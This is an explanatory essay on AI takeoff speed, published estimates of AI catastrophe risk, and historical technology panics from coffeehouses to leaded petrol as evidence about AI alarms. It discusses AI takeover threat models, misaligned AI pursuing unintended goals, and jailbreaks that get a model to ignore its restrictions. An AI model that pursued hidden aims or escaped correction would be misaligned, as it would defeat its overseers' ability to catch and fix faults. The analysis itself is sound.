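# Gradual or fast AI takeoff, and what past technology panics say about AI risk estimates

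## Takeoff speed, risk estimates and how they are connected

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Nobody knows whether one will happen, but many AI researchers expect it, and some of them think it could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Their published estimates of that risk range from a few per cent to above 90 per cent. People who favour the lower numbers argue mainly that earlier alarms about technology mostly proved false, and that AI will improve gradually enough for people to notice and correct what goes wrong.

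Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and it is the usual reason people expect a very fast takeoff.

### How long, how smooth and how soon

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of human-level machine intelligence to that of superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, adds that the duration affects which responses are feasible. A legislature can do a lot in decades and perhaps something in two years. In a takeoff of a few days, people would have only the safeguards they had already put in place.

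An AI takeoff can be very fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump in some measure of progress far above what its earlier trend predicted. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Progress could be smooth from month to month even though the whole sequence would take about four years at most.

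When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast it goes. People in the field say "short timelines" when they mean that very capable AI will arrive soon, however long the takeoff then lasts. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) forecasts the two separately. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then gives a 25% chance that it will take less than one year to get from that point to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. He could move the first forecast by a decade without changing the second. Some people favour an early start followed by a long, smooth takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for this view (AGI, artificial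 general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks). The start date and the speed still interact, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems have only those years to change the economy.

### Christiano's output test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for slow takeoff that does not require agreement on when AI has reached "human level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces his wording, which also applies the pattern to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Christiano's underlying idea was that weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrived. Takeoff is fast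 in this sense if the decisive gain in capability comes before weaker systems have had comparable effects.

Output growing at a constant yearly rate g doubles in n years when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2. Doubling in four years therefore takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At an ordinary 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. So even Christiano's "slow" case means four years of growth at roughly six times the ordinary pace. It would probably count as moderate in Bostrom's categories because it could be over in a few years, which makes "gradual" a less misleading word for it than "slow".

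How abrupt a gradual takeoff could feel is clear from an example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and suppose that AI output triples every year. Holding human output fixed at 1 gives this path:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
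| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4 even if the human part doesn't grow, and with any ordinary growth in that part it more than doubles (at 3% growth, total output rises by a factor of about 2.2). The first one-year doubling comes later, in year 5, so this takeoff passes Christiano's test. But an economist watching only the growth figures would see nothing very odd until about year 2, and three years later the economy would be doubling annually.

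The result also depends on the assumed growth rate. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was half of human output. Over the four years before that, the total would have grown by only about half, or by some 70% if the human part grew 3% a year, so the takeoff would fail the test for being gradual. In this toy economy, the line between gradual and fast falls somewhere between tripling and quadrupling each year, a smaller difference than the two words suggest.

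AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, searched estimates of gross world product for past failures of a generalised version of the test, meaning periods in which output doubled in n years without ever having doubled in as few as 4n years. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the Industrial Revolution did not qualify. A fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in about five thousand years, although the estimates for the early periods are sparse and a doubling that took a millennium is very different from one that takes a year.

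Some people disagree with using economic output to measure takeoff speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, has said he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case neither doubling would happen.

### What the risk estimates refer to

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Alexander, March 2023) lists risk estimates from people who were already worried about AI. The list records their views at that time, and some of them have since changed their minds.

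| Who | Estimate, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working on AI alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, "on a somewhat related question" | 50% |
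| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 90% |

Alexander warned that the list made Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%. There were others, but he had trouble thinking of any who were both famous and on record with a number. Most of the entries are moderate, in the sense that they fall between about 1% and about a third.

The percentages in the column are estimates of different things. Aaronson had written that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and some readers mistook this for his forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he then gave an actual forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century much higher, and expected AI to be involved somehow in any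 such catastrophe because he expected it to be involved in everything.

Christiano's 10–20% estimate was for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports that, in the same podcast interview, he put the chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level closer to 50/50. Alexander's figures from June 2026 vary just as much with the event. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human power to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values. His estimates therefore come to about 20% for extinction and 44% for any permanent catastrophe (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%).

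Risk estimates also depend on when people expect takeoff to begin. MacAskill's 3% and Lifland's 35% are both estimates of the chance of an AI takeover this century. But Lifland thought AI powerful enough to transform the world had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and he inferred that MacAskill put the chance at about a third. Dividing each risk estimate by the chance of arrival gives the risk if such AI does arrive, which is about 9% for MacAskill and 44% for Lifland. This reduces the gap between them from about twelvefold to fivefold, and the rest of the original gap comes from their disagreement about when takeoff will begin.

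Reporters can misstate the period a risk estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four.

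Estimates of the probability of AI doom have remained far apart since 2023. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates ranging from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Scribner also notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, offered 10–20% and added that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

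The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base an objection on that admission in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argue that almost all other quantitative forecasts that reach policymakers come from a validated model or method, while these do not, so the percentages make vague intuitions look more precise than they are. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel.

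Critics are right that AI risk estimates are imprecise. Christiano has told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and Alexander concedes that he may be attached to 20% partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low. The difference between 2% and 3% probably means nothing, but the difference between 3% and 90% reflects different beliefs about how AI will develop. Evidence can support or weaken those beliefs even if it can't produce a percentage.

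### Why speed matters for risk

Besides deliberate misuse, the danger behind most of these estimates is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. In Alexander's example, engineers train a system to make cake, but it ends up pursuing a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake is a 94% match for that arrangement, while some useless crystal is a 99.9% match.

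Engineers make most technologies safe by watching early versions fail and fixing what went wrong. With AI, this works only while a faulty system is too weak to do irreparable damage, and only if people have time to study the fault before a much stronger system arrives. A faster takeoff leaves less time and fewer intermediate systems to learn from. If developers produce a new generation of models every six months, a four-year takeoff contains about eight generations, while a one-week takeoff contains none. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now patch them in the next version, but in a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such flaw before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards. More time helps only if people can detect the faults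 and act on them, and a slow takeoff also gives very capable AI longer to destabilise the world before much stronger systems arrive. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* therefore concludes that a slow takeoff seems likelier on the whole to end well, but is not unambiguously safer.

### Two different arguments for a lower number

People who appeal to past technology panics usually want to defend a risk estimate near zero. They argue that most earlier alarms came to nothing, so they expect the same of the alarm about AI, and this argument doesn't depend on any theory of how AI works. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a more general form of this attitude, which he calls default scepticism. On this view, crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history starts out with a low probability,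 whatever the details. Someone who reasons this way has little need to ask how fast takeoff would be.

People who argue that AI progress will be gradual usually have moderate risk estimates, and they accept much of what the more alarmed side believes. Alexander accepted in 2023 that AI might eventually be able to kill everyone, but he kept his risk estimate at 33% because he expected weaker, mostly cooperative systems to come first and help people prepare. Williams finds the same concession among the critics he takes most seriously, whose best arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

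Each argument is only loosely tied to an estimate, and a person can accept both arguments. Alexander gives some weight to the rule of thumb that "nothing ever happens", though he uses it to allow for AGI arriving late, not to lower his estimate of the danger once it arrives. But the two arguments can fail separately. If the record of false alarms proved worthless as a guide to AI, the near-zero estimate would lose its main support, while Christiano's 10–20% would not change, because it never rested on that record. To raise a moderate estimate, a critic would have to show that weaker systems will not come early enough to learn from, or that people will fail to learn from them.

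## Past technology panics and what became of them

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics "all of which have proven to be wrong". According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun has compared the fear of AI to an old fear of coffee. Some of the earlier fears were mistaken, but others were partly or entirely right.

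A technology panic here means widespread alarm about a new technology, whether or not the alarm was justified. The table sorts ten well-known cases by outcome. It includes *The Population Bomb*, which was about population growth rather than technology, because it comes up so often in these arguments. The cases aren't a random sample, so they show how an alarm can end but not how likely each ending is.

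| Outcome | Case | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| The fear was false | Novels, comics and video games | Addiction, immorality and violence among the young |
| The fear was false | *The Population Bomb* (1968) | Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine |
| The fear was false | Recombinant DNA (1970s) | Dangerous new germs escaping from laboratories |
| The fear was false | Particle colliders (1999 and 2008) | Destruction of the Earth |
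| The fear was partly right | Machine looms and the Luddites (1811–16) | Loss of work, wages and skilled trades |
| The fear was partly right | Coffeehouses (1660s–1680s) | Sedition, idleness and unmanly men |
| Action averted the harm | CFCs and the ozone layer (1974) | More ultraviolet light and more skin cancer |
| Action averted the harm | The year-2000 computer fault | Failure of banks, power and transport |
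| The warning was right and heeded late | Leaded petrol (1924) | Slow poisoning of the public |
| The warning was right and heeded late | Tobacco (1950) | Lung cancer |

### Fears that came to nothing

When novels became popular in the eighteenth century, critics warned of a "reading mania" that would lead to recklessness and immoral behaviour. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces much the same worry through radio, comics, television, video games and social media. The evidence was often poor. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to chronic alcoholism. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics and publishers adopted a strict code,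 but adolescent aggression remained a problem. In 2012 Carol Tilley reported, after examining Wertham's papers, that he had falsified some of his evidence.

Critics then blamed video games for aggression. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, the policy analyst Thierer (2013) describes the link between violent media and real violence as hotly disputed, and cites falling rates of murder, robbery and assault among the young. A national decline is hard to reconcile with a large effect, though it can't rule out a small one.

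Calling these media fears false may still be too strong. Orben finds that research rarely settled them, because public concern had usually moved on to a newer technology before researchers had an answer. Familiarity also eases such fears. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Radio drama was probably harmless, but the fact that nobody worries about it any more is weak evidence for that.

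*The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, made the much more specific prediction in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade and that no emergency programme could prevent it. World population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by some 2% a year, and India had just needed huge grain imports to get through two droughts. Lewis cites a similar claim in the *New Republic* in 1964, that the world had entered an age of famine, and later claims that the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, couldn't sustain 4 billion. Famines occurred in the 1970s, in Bangladesh for example, but they were far smaller than predicted, largely because Asian farmers were planting new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice.

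Plant breeders had developed the first of those varieties before the book came out, and Ehrlich had specifically denied that such efforts would be enough, so this is a weak example of a harm that people averted. The fear of overpopulation also did damage. India's government sterilised several million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under coercion.

The alarm over recombinant DNA began with the scientists working on it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of gene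 splicing. They had identified a plausible way the technique could cause harm, but had no evidence that it had harmed anyone.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

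No epidemic followed, but the precautions might have prevented one. Regulators relaxed the rules step by step from the late 1970s, and researchers then did vastly more gene splicing, with no known outbreak from it. This later record is better evidence that most of the experiments were much safer than the scientists had feared, although work with dangerous pathogens still needs tight containment.

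Of the ten cases, only the particle collider involved a clear claim of human extinction. In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, and again in 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, a few critics argued that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Their evidence was that some speculative physical theories allowed such things. Walter Wagner, one of the critics, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider and lost.

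Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than any collider could produce. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. So the physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and which still exist. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone outside it. This was a false alarm about extinction, but physicists could answer it before the machine started because the experiment had in effect already happened many times in nature, and superintelligence has no natural equivalent to check this way.

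The other false alarms concerned smaller harms. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that even the overpopulation alarm predicted that a great many people would die, but not everyone. He adds that several mass-death events of the kind people dread did happen, such as the Black Death and the Second World War. Lewis makes one exception to his own list, nuclear weapons, which he thinks are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

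### Fears that were partly right

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machinery in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They feared that employers would use machines to cut wages and replace skilled workers with cheaper, untrained ones. They had direct evidence, because some employers were already doing this. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

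Lewis treats the Luddites as the start of a long line of mistaken fears about automation, because new jobs eventually outnumbered the ones machines destroyed. He is right about the economy as a whole, but the workers were also right about their own trades. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 40,000 by 1850, and their wages collapsed over the same period. algon33 argues that the prophets of doom were factually right about looms, coffeehouses and television, though the benefits outweighed the losses. The post gives little evidence for most of this, but the weavers are a good example of a prediction that came true.

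The coffeehouse panic is harder to classify than its critics or defenders suggest. England's first coffeehouse opened in Oxford in 1650, and London's first in 1652. Customers came for news and argument as well as coffee, which worried Charles II, who had regained the throne in 1660 after a civil war and the execution of his father. *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan, 2004) describes the king's repeated attempts to control coffeehouses. In 1666 Charles considered closing them all, but his adviser William Coventry objected that the tax on coffee was valuable and that the king's own friends spoke more freely there than anywhere else. In late 1675 a pamphlet accusing the court of wanting absolute rule appeared in the coffeehouses, and Charles decided to ban them.

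*A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, dated 29 December 1675, gave two main reasons for closing coffeehouses: tradesmen were wasting working time in them, and "Idle and disaffected persons" were using them to spread false reports about the government. The ban was to begin on 10 January. On 6 January coffeehouse-keepers petitioned the king, pleading that it would ruin them. His legal advisers couldn't agree on whether he had the power to cancel licences that magistrates had lawfully granted, and on 8 January he gave the keepers until June. He later extended the deadline again, and the ban never took effect.

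Other people objected to the drink itself. The Public Domain Review's *The Lost World of the London Coffeehouse* describes a Women's Petition which claimed that coffee had turned industrious Englishmen into effeminate, babbling layabouts. That fear was silly, and it is the sort people have in mind when they laugh at the coffee panic. The king's fear was better founded. Cowan reports that in October 1676 the government called off a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because news of it had leaked to the London coffeehouses.

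On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander goes further and says that coffeehouse organising contributed to both the Glorious Revolution, which removed Charles's brother James II in 1688, and the French Revolution. The French example is easier to support. Gilpin's *Café Liberté* (2020) counts more than 800 cafés in Paris early in the revolution and describes them as a network for spreading information and shaping opinion. Rotondi's *How Coffee Fueled Revolutions* (2020) says revolutionaries plotted the storming of the Bastille in these cafés.

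The link is looser for England. James issued orders against coffeehouse news in October 1688, as his rule was collapsing, but he fell because a Dutch army landed and many of his officers deserted him. Cowan also warns against picturing the coffeehouses as centres of pure opposition, since parish and ward officials held meetings in them. The coffeehouses probably mattered more by shaping opinion over many years. Borus (2021), in *Coffeehouses, the Shift in English National Sentiment in 1673*, argues that the revolution would have been impossible without a fundamental change in English public opinion at the start of the 1670s.

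Whether the coffeehouse panic was a false alarm depends on which fear you consider and whose interests you count. A king who expected free political talk to weaken the monarchy was broadly right, but most people now are glad that it did, so they remember only the fear of coffee itself.

### Harm that people averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer.

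CFC manufacturers objected that the theory of ozone depletion was unproven. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but countries had no global agreement to cut production. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, a far greater loss than anyone had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and then tightened it into an almost complete ban. The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around the 2060s.

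The year-2000 fault, often called Y2K, arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s computer specialists warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. Engineers had excellent evidence for the fault itself, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened, but predictions of how far the failures would spread were largely guesswork. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Among the few errors that got through, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received the wrong risk estimate for Down's syndrome.

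When prevention works, the public hears a warning and then sees little happen, just as it would after a false alarm. Anyone who counts only the disasters that occurred will therefore mistake a successful warning for a wrong one. People seldom make this error about ozone, because instruments had recorded the hole. Scientists led by Paul Newman at NASA also simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

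Nobody has comparable evidence for Y2K. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs and also had few problems, which suggests that richer countries wasted some money. But Russia relied less on computers, and both countries benefited from fixes that software companies made for all their customers. The repairs probably prevented many expensive faults, but the collapse of society that some people predicted was never likely, so that part of the alarm was a false fear.

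The same reasoning can be used to defend a bad forecast, because a forecaster can always say afterwards that the precautions worked. Supporting that claim requires evidence of what would have happened without them. Relaxing the rules on gene splicing provided such evidence, and it counted against the original fear. In the ozone case, measurements supported the warnings about ozone loss.

### Warnings that people heeded late

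In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. Three years later five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and dozens more fell ill. Public health specialists, among them Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else too. They knew that lead was a poison, but they couldn't yet show that the small amounts in city air did harm. The makers suspended sales while a government-appointed committee compared men exposed to leaded petrol with men who weren't. The committee had only a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926.

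For the next forty years, industry-funded scientists did most of the research. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the end of that decade and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Tobacco followed a similar course. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients, mostly in London hospitals, with 709 patients who had other illnesses. Nearly all men smoked at the time, but non-smokers were about fourteen times rarer among the men with lung cancer (0.3%) than among the other men (4.2%). The cancer patients also included more of the heaviest smokers. American tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up their own research committee, which spent years presenting the question as unsettled. The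 US Surgeon General didn't issue an official report on the danger until 1964. Smoking among American adults has since fallen from over 40% to little more than 10%, but tobacco still kills over 7 million people a year worldwide.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses tobacco and leaded petrol as examples of people worrying too little. These examples also pose a problem for the second argument against high risk estimates, because both harms were gradual. People had decades to notice and correct them, and companies with money at stake used much of that time to delay action.

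### Two accounts of how panics repeat

Orben and Thierer give the best scholarly versions of the claim that technology panics follow a pattern. Orben names hers after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill for ever. Her cycle has four stages:

1. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with some social change that already worries them, such as rising delinquency. They tend to assume that it affects every child in the same way.
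2. Politicians gain attention by taking a stand, and they pass the search for a solution to scientists.
3. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they begin again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole causes harm. Only later do they ask which content affects which children.
4. Before they can give policymakers a useful answer, another technology has become popular and the public has started worrying about that.

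Orben draws on histories of media research, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's work on moral panics, and Thomas Kuhn's description of sciences that have not yet agreed on a basic theory. Her examples are almost all media that young people use for leisure, so the cycle describes the alarm over comics very well but has little to do with alarms over refineries or spray cans. She doesn't try to count how many alarms about technology in general proved right.

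She doesn't conclude that people should worry less, so her work is poor support for dismissing warnings about AI. She expects someone to invent a seriously harmful technology sooner or later, and thinks research and policy move too slowly to catch it. She adopts David Collingridge's 1980 point that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has often come to depend on it and can change it only with difficulty. One of her suggestions is to make policy early, on incomplete evidence, and then keep checking and correcting it.

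Thierer is much more hostile to early regulation. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. He adds "threat inflation" to the sociology of moral panics, borrowing the term from foreign policy studies, where it means attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. He describes a fear cycle in which activists, researchers, journalists and politicians all gain something from alarm and reinforce one another. For instance, security companies have a reason to exaggerate cybercrime, and researchers can get funding more easily for studying a problem than for finding that there isn't one. He is less sure why panics end, but suggests that new fears may crowd out old ones, the media may lose interest, or people may adapt.

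His examples come from information technology, mainly online safety, privacy and cybersecurity. His account is also hard to use for judging a new alarm. He considers threat inflation crucial to every technopanic, and threat inflation means exaggerating a threat, so a justified alarm wouldn't count as a technopanic. You have to work out how serious the threat is before you can know whether the label applies.

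Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the idea of a technopanic to AI and call 2023 and early 2024 banner years for AI technopanics. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* more cautiously suggests that at least some ethical worries about AI may fade, as earlier privacy panics did, from the first portable cameras to drones. People do have incentives to exaggerate AI's dangers, but they would have them whether or not AI was dangerous. The histories of petrol and tobacco show that people can also profit from reassuring the public, and Thierer's account gives this much less attention.

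Thierer warns that repeated false alarms can leave the public unwilling to believe a true one. He prefers to let people experiment, learn and adapt as problems appear, with education in place of most regulation. That would have been good advice for radio and comic books, but it would have worked badly for leaded petrol, because the damage lead does to a child's brain is largely permanent.

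## What a record of false alarms can and cannot show

People have raised alarms about many new technologies, few of which have caused a catastrophe. When one did cause harm, people usually adapted to it or brought it under control. Someone who hears a new alarm should therefore give it a low prior, meaning a low probability before looking at the particular evidence. This is the best version of the argument from past technology panics. It allows for some earlier alarms having been right, so leaded petrol and tobacco don't refute it.

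A defender can add that persuasive details shouldn't raise the probability much. Paul Ehrlich had population figures to support his famine forecast, and the scientists who worried about gene splicing knew more about it than anyone else. If persuasive arguments have often accompanied false alarms, a persuasive argument about AI is weak evidence, and people should rely more on the record.

People usually offer a much weaker version of the argument. They name one or two fears that did not come true, as Yann LeCun did with coffee, and leave the listener to draw the conclusion.

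### Alexander's reply to the coffee comparison

Scott Alexander responded to the coffee comparison on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He said that one mistaken fear is no evidence about the next one, and compared the argument to claiming that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then looked for an interpretation that would make the coffee comparison reasonable.

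A list of past false alarms might be meant to prove that alarms can be false, which refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. It might also be meant to remind listeners of other panics they have heard about. Alexander replied that they could just as easily remember dangers that people took too lightly, such as global warming, the painkiller OxyContin or the growing tension in Europe before 1914. He argued that before using the rule that alarms are usually false, you would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. He suspected that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

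He also considered whether coffee could count as one small piece of evidence among many. Suppose someone says Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If they went looking for points in Russia's favour, you learn almost nothing, because any large army is good at something. You would learn slightly more if they had picked one aspect of the war at random and it favoured Russia. People who mention coffee have likewise picked it because it suits their case.

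Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. The story shows that an expert can wrongly rule out a technology, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

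Alexander is right about single examples, but he asks for slightly the wrong comparison. To judge a new alarm, you need to know how many earlier alarms were false and how many were justified. No long-range forecast preceded the Black Death, which he uses elsewhere as an example of mass death, so it isn't evidence that warnings are reliable. A sceptic can accept that terrible surprises will come and still doubt the people now predicting one. Leaded petrol is a better example for his purpose because specialists gave a specific warning and were right.

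### The nearest thing to a count

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) contains the closest thing to a count of false alarms. Most of the report describes dangers that people were slow to act on. While preparing an earlier volume, published in 2001, its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves to fill the gap.

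Two researchers searched books, papers and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment. Most came from a handful of works, largely by critics of regulation. For each case, the researchers then consulted scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

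They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more, on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the risk wasn't there. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
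| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were all American, and three involved crops or food. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats. Regulators also held back food irradiation for many years after reports that irradiated food had harmed animals.

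The fourth case led to deaths. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford's expert advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. In December officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people, and the flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew at the time and how many people a repeat of 1918 could have killed.

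They judged only 4 of the 88 cases, about 5%, to be real false positives. They conclude that such cases are "few and far between" compared with dangers that people ignored. Their evidence can't support that conclusion, because 5% is the share of alleged false positives that met a strict definition, and nobody knows how many other alarms there were.

The definition excludes many cases that most people would call false alarms. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the scare doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. A scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer is on the list but isn't counted as a false alarm, for the same reason. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain ones were false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the list. That is probably too high, since the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive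 device that injured many women. But some of the uncertain cases now look more like false alarms. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Even if all 88 cases were judged correctly, they wouldn't give a general rate of false alarms. The list started from complaints about over-regulation, so it leaves out warnings that everyone accepts as justified, as well as panics about novels and comic books. Regulators filter the cases too. Hansen and Tickner argue that agencies tend to be slow and would rather miss a danger than act against a harmless product. If so, false positives would be rare among regulated risks even if false alarms were common in newspapers. The rest of the European Environment Agency's project can't supply the missing cases, because only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

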